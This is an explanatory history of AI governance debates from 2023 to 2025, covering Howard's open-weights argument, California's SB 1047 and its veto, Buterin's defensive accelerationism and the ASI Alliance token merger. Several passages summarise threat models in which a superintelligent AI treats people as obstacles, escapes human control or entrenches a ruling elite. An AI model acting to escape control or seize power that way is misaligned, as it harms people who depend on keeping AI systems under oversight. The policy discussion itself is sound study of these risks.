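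Andreessen wrote in the manifesto that markets prevent monopoly, and he had argued in the June essay that the owner of a technology gets richest by selling it to all eight billion people. He also cited the economist William Nordhaus for the claim that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. That figure is an average for the American economy over several decades, and a company without serious rivals could keep more. Selling AI to everyone also does not give everyone control over it. A chatbot's customers cannot inspect or change the model, and they lose access if the company withdraws it.

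### Howard's case for open access

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), published in July, does not mention e/acc or draw on it. It began as a "red team" review, a deliberate search for weaknesses, of a white paper called "Frontier AI Regulation". Many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI or Google. It proposed safety standards for the most capable models and an authority that could punish violations or license companies to deploy models, and perhaps to develop them. Howard worked closely with people he disagreed with. Yo Shavit, a co-author of the white paper, helped him strengthen the critique, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reviewed it.

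Andreessen dismissed the danger, but Howard assumed for the sake of argument that AI might become the most powerful technology in history. If it did not, he thought, the proposed rules would be unnecessary at worst and might give a few companies an advantage, which society could tolerate. He worried about what the rules would do if the warnings were right.

He reasoned that nobody can build a model that does almost anything but is impossible to misuse, just as nobody can build such a computer or pen. A regulator that insists on safe models can therefore approve only restricted access, such as a chat window, while the company keeps the weights. People with the weights can retrain the model, study its workings and use it for any purpose, while everyone else gets a narrow service. The gap grows because better AI helps its owners build better AI. A board that decided who could build such models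 might become the most powerful group in the world, and the companies it supervised would have a strong incentive to capture it.

Howard also doubted that the rules would keep models away from dangerous people. Weights are a file, which a thief or a bribed employee can copy. He estimated that hundreds of companies, and most governments, could afford the $100 million or so that a leading model then cost to train. Volunteers could pool their gaming hardware over the internet, as they had done for scientific projects. Preventing all this would mean building surveillance into every chip. He expected a society of "haves", including large companies, governments and organized crime, and "have-nots" who obeyed the law.

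Howard's argument is partly in tension with itself. If weights leak easily, a few companies cannot keep a monopoly over them, and if companies can guard them well, limits on their spread may work. His division between haves and have-nots partly resolves the tension, since a leak might reach the ruthless and well connected but not the public. The one large leak he could have examined did reach the public. Within weeks of LLaMA's weights appearing online in March 2023, hobbyists were running the model on their laptops, though no law threatened them with punishment for it.

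His alternative was to regulate how people use AI. People who did harm with a model would be liable for it, and anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. Society would also secure the technologies that AI could help people misuse. If a desktop DNA printer could make a dangerous pathogen, securing every such printer would be a big job, but easier than policing every computer. This part of the essay holds up well, and many people who worry about AI and biological weapons also want controls on DNA synthesis.

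He was less convincing when he argued that developing a model cannot be harmful because only its use does harm. Companies use their models when testing them during development, and a thief can take the weights before any release. Liability is also a poor deterrent for terrorists, and it does nothing for people who have already died. To show that there was time to wait, he cited an analysis that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%, far lower than most forecasts even then.

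Unlike Andreessen, Howard thought AI was already concentrating without any help from regulators. Google had more data than anyone else, its own chips and data centres, and products that brought in still more data. Howard thought licensing would make this concentration worse but that avoiding licensing would not reverse it, so he relied on donors, governments, universities and other companies to pay for open models that could compete.

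### What SB 1047 would have required

The first large American measure, President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, required companies to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). They had to describe how they protected the weights and share the results of safety tests, but they did not need permission to build or release a model. No company had announced a model that large. Biden also ordered a study of open weights, and in July 2024 the Commerce Department agency that carried it out recommended monitoring them without restricting them for the time being.

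In February 2024, the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced a stronger measure, Senate Bill 1047, which drew on ideas in Biden's order, as Inside Global Tech noted. An early version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and models that someone could reasonably expect to perform as well, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The accusation of serving monopoly would have fitted that version fairly well, because training methods improve, and within a few years a startup with a small budget might have matched the leading companies' 2024 models and come under the law.

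The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was different. It covered a company's own model only if training it used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at market prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further on new data, became a developer in its own right only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million.

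| What a company does | Would it have had a developer's duties? |
|---|---|
| Trains its own model with 10²⁵ operations for $15 million | No |
| Trains its own model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations for $150 million | Yes |
| Trains its own model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations for $80 million, after prices fall | No, because it spends less than $100 million |
| Spends $1 million fine-tuning another company's covered model | No |
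| Spends $40 million fine-tuning a covered model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations | Yes |

As computing became cheaper, a training run of a given size could have fallen outside the bill's scope. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation, so officials could not have lowered them enough to cover ordinary startups. Wiener made the same point to critics, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

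Before training a model, developers above SB 1047's threshold would have had to protect it against theft, make sure they could shut it down, and write and publish a safety plan. They would not have needed a licence. From 2026 they would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. They could not have released a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or something comparably grave. Harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere would not have counted. The blogger thezvi,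 who writes about AI risk, said in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the duties mostly amounted to having a safety policy, publishing it and following it.

The same duties were harder to meet for developers of open weights. The shutdown rule applied only to copies that the developer still controlled, so it did not make open release impossible, though many opponents had feared it would. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described the rule the same way. But the safety plan had to assess what might happen when other people modified the model, for instance by stripping out its safeguards. After publishing its weights, a company can no longer watch for misuse, fix a fault or cut off a customer, so it has to be confident in the model before release.

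Howard had argued that an open model can never offer the same guarantees as a closed one. The bill required reasonable care instead of a guarantee, which softens the problem, but a cautious legal department might still have advised against publishing. Poor drafting added to the uncertainty. Read literally, the clause on fine-tuned copies covered only those whose fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, leaving out the cheap modifications most people make.

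In practice, the open-weight developer most exposed was Meta, one of the richest companies in the world. Even its largest open model that summer, Llama 3.1, had used only about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, below the bill's threshold. A startup that built on Llama would have had no obligations under the bill, but it did depend on Meta continuing to release its models. If the law had led Meta to keep its next model private, small companies would have lost a resource they could not replace. This indirect effect is the strongest argument that SB 1047 would have concentrated power.

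But the bill would also have set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access for researchers and startups, if the Legislature later paid for it.

### Who lobbied for what

Most large labs opposed California's SB 1047, which counts against the charge that they promote safety rules to protect themselves. OpenAI came out against the bill in August 2024, fifteen months after Altman had asked for licences. It argued that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government and that a state law could drive talent out of California. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) lists OpenAI among the bill's Silicon Valley opponents. Google and Meta also objected, and Meta complained that open-source developers would be liable for what other people did with their models.

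In July Anthropic asked legislators to drop a planned state agency for frontier models from the bill and to limit penalties imposed before any harm had occurred. After they made many of the changes it wanted, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. It still found parts of the text "concerning or ambiguous to us", West Hawaii Today reported. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building a very large data centre and would probably have come under the law, supported the bill, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, criticized it as a threat to innovation. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading labs signed a letter supporting the bill, which several of those labs officially opposed.

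Supporters of the accusation can fairly reply that a company may like a federal licence it helps to design and dislike a state law that makes it liable. Anthropic already had a written safety policy, so the bill would have cost it less than it cost its rivals, and Musk was suing OpenAI at the time. These motives are plausible, but they concern rivalry among large companies, and the law could not have protected any of them from startups it did not cover. The lobbying suggests that large labs support the rules that suit them and oppose the rest, which is a narrower claim than that safety rules in general serve monopoly.

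Among SB 1047's supporters, Dan Hendrycks came closest to being one of Andreessen's bootleggers. He directed the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, and had co-founded Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI systems for safety. Critics pointed out that compulsory audits could bring Gray Swan customers. In July 2024 Hendrycks said he had given up his stake.

The accusers had larger interests of their own. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), campaigned against the bill along with Y Combinator. a16z had invested in many AI startups and in the French open-weight developer Mistral, and it held shares in OpenAI and xAI. Andreessen himself had sat on Meta's board since 2008. The firm's essay *The Precautionary Empire* repeated the argument about Baptists and bootleggers and gave it as the reason for starting the firm's political programme. In the podcast episode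 *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, a16z's policy staff asked lawmakers to regulate harmful uses and leave model development alone. This position is close to Howard's and is also the one that costs investors in model developers least.

The critic Alan Jacobs wrote of Andreessen's June essay that Andreessen questioned everyone's motives except his own, although he gets richer the more AI succeeds. In Citation Needed, White traced Andreessen's manifesto to fear of regulation and to the damage cryptocurrency investments had done to his firm's reputation. Andreessen had written that anyone who receives a salary or a grant to spread alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger. By that test, an investor who is paid to be hopeful about AI deserves the same suspicion.

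### Why the governor vetoed it

The bill passed both houses by about three to one, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill chose models by size and cost instead of by danger, and did not mention monopoly or regulatory capture. He argued that a small, specialized model might be at least as dangerous as a large one, and that a law that ignored it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would have imposed strict standards on a large system's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting. The law firm Pillsbury had made a similar complaint.

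Newsom's first objection conflicts with the accusers' position. Legislators had added a $100 million floor to protect startups, and that floor was part of what Newsom objected to. A law that followed his reasoning would have to cover smaller companies whose models were dangerous enough. This conflict is hard to avoid, because a threshold based on money spares small developers but misses dangerous models that cost little, and a threshold based on danger makes small developers prove that their models are safe.

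The second objection resembles Howard's preference for regulating use, but Newsom did not share the accusers' view of the risk. He wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve. He also reminded legislators that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were based in the state, which gave him an economic reason for caution. He then asked several academics to advise on new rules, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. She had argued publicly against SB 1047, and a16z had invested in her startup, World Labs. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that relies mainly on disclosure.

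Supporters of the bill replied that the accusers were wrong about who would benefit. Senator Scott Wiener said in a statement that voluntary promises "are not enforceable" and that, after the veto, companies trying to create an extremely powerful technology faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reported that he had earlier described the bill as writing into law commitments that large companies had already made. This reply has some force, because a company that wanted only to look responsible would prefer a promise it can drop to a duty that the attorney general can enforce.

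Not all of the bill's backers were close to the labs. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) is a statement of regret from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Encode Justice is a youth organization, and Economic Security California Action belongs to a wider network that campaigns against monopolies. These supporters saw limits on what large AI companies may do as a way to limit the companies' power.

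### A right to bear models

Verdon discussed the veto that December in an interview with the libertarian magazine Reason. The interview, *Guillaume Verdon*, included in its headline the question of whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", and presented his company's work as a way to prevent any single corporation or government from controlling AGI. The Second Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to keep and bear arms, and many of its defenders value it as a check on tyranny. By analogy, people would have a right to own a capable model and the hardware to run it, and the state could not require a licence.

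Andreessen complained that incumbents would corrupt the regulator. The analogy between AI and arms implies a different objection, that even an honest regulator is a danger once the state and a few approved companies hold all the powerful systems.

The comparison with guns also has problems. American law lets the government restrict machine guns and keep weapons from some people, so a right to AI would leave open which models it covers. A rifle is little use against an army, and an old model on a home computer may be equally little use against a government with 100,000 of the newest chips. Owning a model protects people only if it is not too far behind the government's. SB 1047 would not have stopped anyone from running a model at home, because its duties fell on developers who spent tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

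A deeper problem is that citizens rely on companies to supply open models. People who download the weights can use a model in private, and no company can take their copy back. By 2024 Mistral and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were also publishing capable models, so users did not depend on Meta alone. But each company decided for itself what to train, when to publish and on what terms. Meta's licence for Llama required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

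Publishing models this way decentralizes only the weights, as the LLaMA leak did. Andreessen, who wanted no barriers to open source, sat on the board of Meta, whose open models mattered most. Howard hoped for a broader base of funders, but in 2024 only a few large companies and well-financed startups were training models near the frontier. People who wanted a model that no company could withhold would have to pay for the training themselves and find a way to divide the cost and the control.

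## Buterin's defensive accelerationism, 2023–2024

Vitalik Buterin had worked on decentralized computing for a decade and co-founded Ethereum, the blockchain on which SingularityNET built its marketplace. On 27 November 2023, he published *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), a reply to Marc Andreessen's manifesto of the previous month. He proposed defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that favour defence and spread power while taking more care over the others. He shared e/acc's fear of central control, but he also saw roughly a 10% chance that AI would lead to a disaster on the scale of human extinction.

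Buterin later told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization with roots in effective altruism, that the fight over Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI that month helped prompt the essay. Ethereum developers had also been asking him what their work was for if AI was about to overturn everything. He took comments from both camps before publishing. He thanked, among others, Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute.

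### What he granted each side

Buterin agreed with Andreessen that delaying technology leads to deaths. A chart of life expectancy over the past century shows dips for the world wars, the 1918 flu and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, but the overall rise is larger than any of them. He thought American regulators were far too slow to approve drugs. He was uneasy about slowing even one field, because fields depend on one another.

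Buterin thought progress needed deliberate effort, whereas Andreessen and e/acc's founders attribute it to markets, which they call the "techno-capital machine". He pointed to the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it. Solar panels became cheap partly because decades of worry about the climate had moved engineers, companies and governments to work on them. He illustrated his view with a cartoon of a man with a bear behind him, on a road that forks ahead towards a bright castle and a dark one. In his version of the accelerationists' picture, the road has no fork, so the man only has to run.

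Buterin agreed with people cautious about AI that it may be a new kind of mind and not just another tool. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and when nobody can interfere, so a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, might treat people as an obstacle whatever its goal. Buterin expected some people to survive a nuclear war, an artificial pandemic or the worst climate change, but thought a hostile superintelligence might leave none.

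He supported this with a 2022 survey in which, he wrote, machine learning researchers put the chance that AI will literally kill everyone at 5–10%. That slightly overstates the result, since the questions also covered outcomes about as bad as extinction, such as permanent loss of control, and most of the researchers invited did not reply. By March 2024 he had lowered his own estimate to 8% or 9%, because AI seemed to him to have improved less over the previous year than over the year before.

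Buterin took the fear of tyranny just as seriously. Despots have always had to delegate because they cannot watch everyone, which has left places where opponents could regroup. He reasoned that AI could remove this limit. If 500 employees at OpenAI could serve over 100 million customers, similar tools might let a political elite of 500 control a whole country. He told 80,000 Hours that the Russian authorities already let protests go ahead, identify the participants with cameras and facial recognition, and arrest them days or months later. An army of robots would also remove the soldiers who might refuse an order.

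### What the "d" stands for

Buterin let the "d" stand for defence, decentralization, democracy and differential. "Differential" comes from "differential technology development", the idea in effective altruist writing that people should develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against, because the order of inventions matters. The other three words describe the kind of protection he wanted, which should not depend on a powerful authority.

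Buterin used historical examples to argue that decentralization is easier where defence is easier. Switzerland leaves much of its government to its cantons and decides major questions by referendum, which he thought was possible partly because its mountains are hard to invade. He drew the same lesson from the anthropologist James C. Scott's account of stateless peoples in the highlands of Southeast Asia. He contrasted these with the open Eurasian steppe, where attackers could strike easily and people had to conquer or be conquered, which led to harsh government.

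A second argument came from Gitcoin Grants, an Ethereum community scheme that matches small donations to public projects and gives more to projects with many donors. Some of the money went to Twitter influencers whom other participants considered harmful, so Buterin suggested letting people pay to reduce a project's share, an idea many participants hated. He concluded that groups can agree fairly easily on what to reward but struggle to punish without turning into a mob, and that this is why even democratic organizations often leave punishment to a central board. A community that can protect itself needs less punishment. Faster vaccines, for example, give governments less reason to restrict people who might spread a disease.

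Buterin's historical argument has exceptions. Medieval castles were excellent defences, and lords used them against their own peasants as well as against kings. Britain, which Buterin cited as an open-minded sea power, was hard to invade and conquered about a quarter of the world. Strong defences protect whoever already rules a place, so they spread power only if ordinary people hold them too.

### Four kinds of defence

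Buterin divided defence into the world of atoms and the world of bits. The first covers large physical threats and microscopic ones, chiefly disease. The second covers cyberdefence, where reasonable people agree on who the attacker is, and "info-defence", where they may disagree.

Buterin prioritized resilience over weapons in dealing with large physical threats. He expected broken supply chains to cause most deaths in a nuclear war, rather than blast and radiation, so he wanted communities to be able to manage without distant suppliers. His example was Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected after Russia's invasion. Starlink's ground equipment is decentralized, but SpaceX owns the satellites. In 2022, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

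To limit disease, he recommended cleaning indoor air with filters or ultraviolet light. In his worst case, someone releases a virus so contagious that each infected person passes it to 18 others. He thought clean air might cut that to nine or fewer without anyone changing their behaviour. Even at nine, about 89% of people would have to be immune to stop the epidemic growing, compared with 94% at 18, so he also wanted early detection through wastewater and nasal vaccines that people could give themselves.

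Buterin had already funded defensive technology, more or less by accident. In 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, gave him a large share of their tokens, and he gave many of them to an Indian COVID-19 relief fund. He expected the fund to raise at most $25 million from them, but it raised about $470 million. Part of the money went to Balvi, which funds research on airborne disease and requires its projects to be open source.

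Buterin's main example of cyberdefence was the zero-knowledge proof, a method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. A person could prove that they hold a valid passport from some country without showing which citizen they are. A website could then admit each real person once and keep out an attacker with a million fake accounts, without any company holding a list of names. Zero-knowledge proofs are d/acc's closest link to Ethereum, because they can restore the privacy that users lose when anyone can check a public blockchain's entries. Zupass, an app that came out of Buterin's 2023 Zuzalu gathering in Montenegro, already used such proofs for event tickets and anonymous votes.

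For info-defence, Buterin chose Community Notes, the system on X, formerly Twitter, that lets users attach corrections to other people's posts. Its software estimates how helpful each note is and how strongly it leans to one political side, instead of simply showing the most popular notes. It also gives every user a similar score for leaning. In simplified form, it predicts a user's rating as the note's helpfulness plus the product of the note's and the user's leanings. The numbers below are invented.

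| | Partisan note | Factual note |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Leaning | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Rating from a user with leaning +1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Rating from a user with leaning −1 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| Average rating if 90% of voters lean +1 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The partisan note has a higher average rating because most of the voters share its politics, but the factual note has a higher helpfulness score, which is the one the system uses. Buterin reviewed real Community Notes and found that the scores worked much as intended. He acknowledged that notes about the war in Gaza often appeared a day late, after people had made up their minds, and that groups of accounts seemed to be voting down notes about Ukraine. X, which owns the platform, can also change or remove the system.

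Buterin admitted that he was stretching the word "defence" to cover some of his examples, such as software that helps a divided group find points of agreement. He called those "democracy acceleration". Ethereum had shown the need for them in 2016, when its community used a poll called Carbonvote to help decide whether to reverse a large theft. The poll weighted votes by how much of Ethereum's currency each voter held, so a few wealthy holders dominated the result. Buterin wanted future polls to count evidence of participation as well as money.

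### One guardian or many rivals

Buterin complained that far too many plans to save the world give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hope that it acts wisely. He cited OpenAI as an example. Its board was meant to restrain the pursuit of profit, but it would not explain why it had dismissed Altman, who returned after employees threatened to leave. Buterin had the same concern about states, and he thought e/acc supporters' enthusiasm for American military technology made sense only if America would always be both dominant and good.

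He also doubted proposals to give one multinational body the sole right to build superintelligence, because if it succeeded it would in effect become a world government. He had the same worry about a worldwide pause, because any authority strong enough to stop people from building something worth trillions of dollars would attract factions that wanted to use it for other ends. They might, for example, use it to ban the genetic enhancement of human intelligence, a technology Buterin favoured.

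Buterin ran nine polls, one for each of three possible monopolists on each of three social media platforms. Respondents chose between letting one body develop advanced AI with a ten-year head start and delaying it by ten years for everyone. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) pointed out that Buterin's followers tend to be people who want alternatives to state currencies, so their dislike of central control is unsurprising. The polls are weak evidence about the wider public, but they suggest that many people in the crypto world would rather wait for AI than let one organization have it first.

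Buterin drew an unusual policy idea from them. He wondered whether banning extremely advanced AI research and requiring open source for whatever stayed legal might be more popular than the licences Altman had requested. In the 80,000 Hours interview he also suggested exempting any model small enough to run on ordinary consumer hardware. He reasoned that open models give people privacy and independence only if they can run them.

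The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suspected that arguments about AI risk were often really about trust in authority. He had grown up in Australia under governments that made mistakes but generally meant well. Buterin replied that he was from Russia, and that people who might let their own government control superintelligence would feel differently if they had to accept a major government picked at random.

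Opponents of a single guardian AI usually want many competing AIs, so that none can dominate. Buterin called this "polytheistic AI" and doubted that the balance would last. He cited Ethereum's attempt to prevent any one program from running more than half of its network. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from over 70% to under 45%, but only because people worked to reduce it. He argued that superintelligence would be harder to keep in balance, because a developer's lead could grow by itself.

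Suppose one developer starts with a capability of 1.1 and its rival with 1.0. If both double every year, the leader stays 10% ahead. But if better AI speeds up AI research, so that, for example, each developer's yearly growth rate equals its current capability, the leader increases its percentage lead.

| Years elapsed | Leader | Rival | Leader's multiple of rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
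| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

No real developer could follow this curve for long, since chips and data run short and rivals copy one another. But the form of growth matters, because the lead would not widen under the steady exponential growth that Verdon expected. Buterin did not claim to know which kind of growth would occur, and thought it unwise to depend on the favourable one. Nielsen agreed, since one firm often takes most of an information market. Even a stable balance would not have satisfied Buterin, because he thought superintelligent AIs would then make every important decision and people would live as their pets.

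### Tools first, then merging

Buterin's alternative was AI that people work with at each step instead of AI that replaces them. Most image generators in 2023 took a single instruction and returned a finished picture. He preferred software in which the artist and the AI revise a draft together, and he had used an image model this way, sometimes going through 20 rounds of corrections. He thought this approach might also be safer, because people who give feedback at each step have less reason to hand the planning over to the AI, and the AI has less opportunity to pursue something they did not intend.

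Buterin did not expect handheld tools to be enough for people to keep up with AI. He reasoned that somebody would eventually build a superintelligence that no team using keyboards could match, unless a world government could find every small group experimenting on its own computers. People would therefore need a closer connection to machines, starting with brain–computer interfaces, which pass signals directly between a brain and a computer, and perhaps ending with copies of human minds running as software. He wanted an open-source movement with a strong focus on security to lead this work, because a company that controlled a brain–computer interface could read its users' thoughts.

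Nielsen doubted that open source would protect people from the makers of such devices. He was free to change his open-source browser, but he used what its developers gave him, as nearly everyone does. He thought the more people depended on technology, the more power its makers would have over them.

Wiblin thought dangerous AI would probably arrive before brain–computer interfaces were ready, and that a system combining humans and AI would lose out anyway, just as building an aeroplane around a bird only makes the aeroplane slower. Buterin answered that flight is easy to specify, while intelligence includes social skills that people evolved over a long history of politics. He added that developers already train AI on human writing.

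That answer may hold for a few years, but it does not remove the competitive pressure. Buterin had argued that civilizations in which humans take a back seat would outperform those that insist on human control, and the same reasoning applies to a person with an implant competing against pure AI. If pure AI is faster, only a rule against it that somebody enforces could protect the slower combination. He conceded to Wiblin that competition among uploaded minds might even favour those with less and less consciousness, and joked that he might then leave by spacecraft at 99% of the speed of light.

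### Praise, money and a day at Devcon

Fortune covered the 10,000-word essay within days as a response to Andreessen. Wiblin believed it might be the only piece that both Andreessen and a popular account warning that AI will kill everyone had shared with approval. Buterin thought this was because he had taken both extinction and world dictatorship seriously, while most writers picked one. Wiblin suggested a less flattering explanation to him, that he had not chosen a side. In one list in the essay, Buterin tells e/acc supporters, effective altruists, libertarians and several other groups that d/acc is a version of what they already believe.

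The critics Buterin heard from mostly liked the goals but doubted the means. Some asked what use a programme of vaccines and secure software would be if superintelligence was five years away. He replied that his own forecasts ranged from five years to 500, so it made sense to prepare for long timelines as well as short ones. He worried more that people would relabel their existing work. He said that when he recommended something to the Ethereum community, people tended to change about 10% of what they did and describe the other 90% as part of his vision.

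Others asked who would pay for defensive technology. Nielsen wrote that safety is often a public good, which benefits people whether or not they have paid for it, so markets supply too little of it. The makers of COVID-19 vaccines, for example, kept only a small part of the value they created. He thought Buterin had left open how to make such work more profitable. Buterin's own biodefence money came from a windfall in a joke cryptocurrency, which is not a reliable source of funding. Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator whose co-founder Matt Clifford had helped lead Britain's first AI Safety Summit, made an early attempt to address the problem. It opened a programme for defensive technology that paid founders' living costs for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in each company.

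The idea also became part of Ethereum's own events. The Ethereum Foundation (2024), which supports the network's development, announced a "d/acc Discovery Day" at Devcon, its developer conference, in Bangkok that November. Buterin led it with Vincent Weisser, a co-founder of Prime Intellect, which trains AI models on computers in many places. Buterin gave a ten-minute opening talk, *The d/acc Vision* (2024). In *The political economy of d/acc*, the economist Eli Dourado (2024) argued that private groups have paid for public goods many times in economic history and that the same methods might reduce AI risk without central control.

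The organizers listed "decentralized AI" among the day's themes, alongside biodefence, secure cryptography and physical resilience. That went beyond Buterin's essay, in which he did not treat spreading AI models or computing power as a defence in itself and was sceptical of a world with many superintelligences. The theme suited companies like Weisser's. It also made it easier to do the relabelling that Buterin had worried about, since a project can distribute its computing without making anyone safer.

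### Can AI be sorted?

D/acc relies on people being able to distinguish defensive from offensive technology. An air filter is easy to classify, but many other technologies are not. Nielsen noted that countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive, and that a group can kill people by withholding a vaccine, though this does not make the vaccine a weapon. He considered most technologies dual-use, meaning that they have both harmful and helpful uses.

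Buterin had expected this objection. He compared "defence" to "freedom", a word whose exact meaning people dispute without giving up on the idea. That is a fair reply about technology in general, but the difficulty is central to AI. A model that designs medicines can also design poisons, and a model that finds flaws in software can help a programmer fix them or an attacker exploit them. Companies build both abilities into the same system during the same training run, so nobody can speed up one without the other.

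Buterin thought software defenders would eventually win even if attackers had the same AI. Developers could run a very good bug-finder on their code before releasing it, leaving attackers nothing to find. This depends on defenders getting the tool no later than attackers and also fixing old programs still in wide use. Wiblin pointed out that people can't rewrite the human body the way they can quickly rewrite faulty code. Buterin replied that machines could protect people from danger, as some cryptocurrency wallets already do by warning users about suspicious payments. Against a new disease, clean air and fast vaccines would provide that protection.

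Wei Dai, an early designer of digital money, objected more broadly that AI would speed up every branch of science at once, and that a decisive advantage for attackers in a single branch might be enough to cause extinction. Buterin answered that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Cannons made castles obsolete, but he thought it unclear whether war as a whole favours attackers more now than it did a thousand years ago. However, European engineers needed decades to develop fortresses that could withstand cannon fire, and people might not have that long to answer a weapon designed by AI. Buterin accepted that even if defence eventually wins, the period before then could be very dangerous.

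When he wrote about AI itself, Buterin mostly asked whether a system extends what people can do or acts independently of them, and he wanted developers to work on the first kind. This test is easier to apply than the division into attack and defence. It could reduce the risk that AI escapes human control, but it would still allow an AI assistant that helps a terrorist.

Nielsen's main reservation was about what he called "recipes for ruin", similar to the cheap and easy means of mass destruction in Bostrom's paper. He found d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, but if they do, he considered it a good start that left the main problem unsolved, because the only protection would be for nobody to discover them. Some people in the AI safety movement also thought that speeding up defences was not enough without slowing or stopping the most dangerous work. In March 2024 Buterin told 80,000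 Hours that the next decade might show that specific fields have to slow down as well.

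## Crypto projects take up the argument, 2024–2025

While Buterin worried that people would relabel their existing work as d/acc, other crypto founders were presenting their tokens as a defence against an AGI monopoly. On 30 January 2024 he published an essay on combining crypto with AI. Crypto Craft's *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications* reproduces its opening, in which he wrote that links between the two were easy to find "at a superficial vibe level", such as the idea that decentralized crypto can balance out centralized AI. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin details four ways cryptocurrency and AI can overlap* reported that he advised developers to be careful in high-risk settings. The prices of AI-related tokens rose after the essay appeared, according to Blockworks' *It’s Vitalik’s birthday today — and he’s optimistic on crypto-AI integrations*.

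### The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance

On 27 March 2024 three crypto companies, Goertzel's SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, announced that they would merge their tokens. Fetch.ai builds software agents that act for their users, and Ocean Protocol runs a market for data. In *Fetch.ai, Singularitynet and Ocean Protocol Unite to Create the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2024), the partners argued that the benefits of superintelligence are so great that they "should not be controlled by the few and must therefore be decentralized". They promised "exit ramps" from the big technology companies, which can lock customers in, bias a system or ban a user, who then loses years of work and contacts.

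The "therefore" skips a step, because large benefits are a reason to share a technology widely but not necessarily to share control of it. A country can distribute a power station's output without giving every household a role in running it. The partners were most specific about computing, since they hoped to use the size of the merged token to obtain chips and energy.

The merger worked like a share swap. Fetch.ai's token, FET, would be renamed ASI. The partners would create about 1.48 billion more ASI tokens and exchange them for SingularityNET's token, by then called AGIX, and Ocean's token, OCEAN, at fixed rates with no deadline. Someone with 1,000 AGIX could claim about 433 ASI.

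| Holders of | ASI tokens for each old token | ASI tokens in total | Share of the new supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| FET | 1 | 1.15 billion | 44% |
| AGIX | 0.433350 | 867 million | 33% |
| OCEAN | 0.433226 | 611 million | 23% |

The partners valued the Alliance at $7.5 billion, or about $2.85 for each of 2.63 billion tokens. They could not spend that full amount on AI research, because they could sell only the tokens in their own treasuries and large sales would have pushed the price down.

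The three organizations each kept their own legal status, leaders, staff and treasury, and each could leave at any time, as Ocean's foundation did in October 2025. The announcement named four of their leaders to a council that would govern the Alliance: Humayun Sheikh of Fetch.ai as chairman, Goertzel as chief executive, and Trent McConaghy and Bruce Pon of Ocean. Ownership was fairly widespread by number of holders, with some 225,000 wallets holding the three tokens.

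Holders voted on the merger using staked tokens, which are locked up to help run Fetch.ai's network, and larger stakes carried more votes. Valopers' *ASI-01* (2024), the record of the vote on turning FET into ASI, shows 247 million FET in favour and fewer than half a million against. The votes on bringing in AGIX and OCEAN were just as lopsided (Valopers, *ASI-02*, 2024; Valopers, *ASI-03*, 2024). Turnout was about 44% each time, just above the 40% minimum. Because many holders had not staked their tokens, the 247 million FET in favour made up only about a fifth of all FET.

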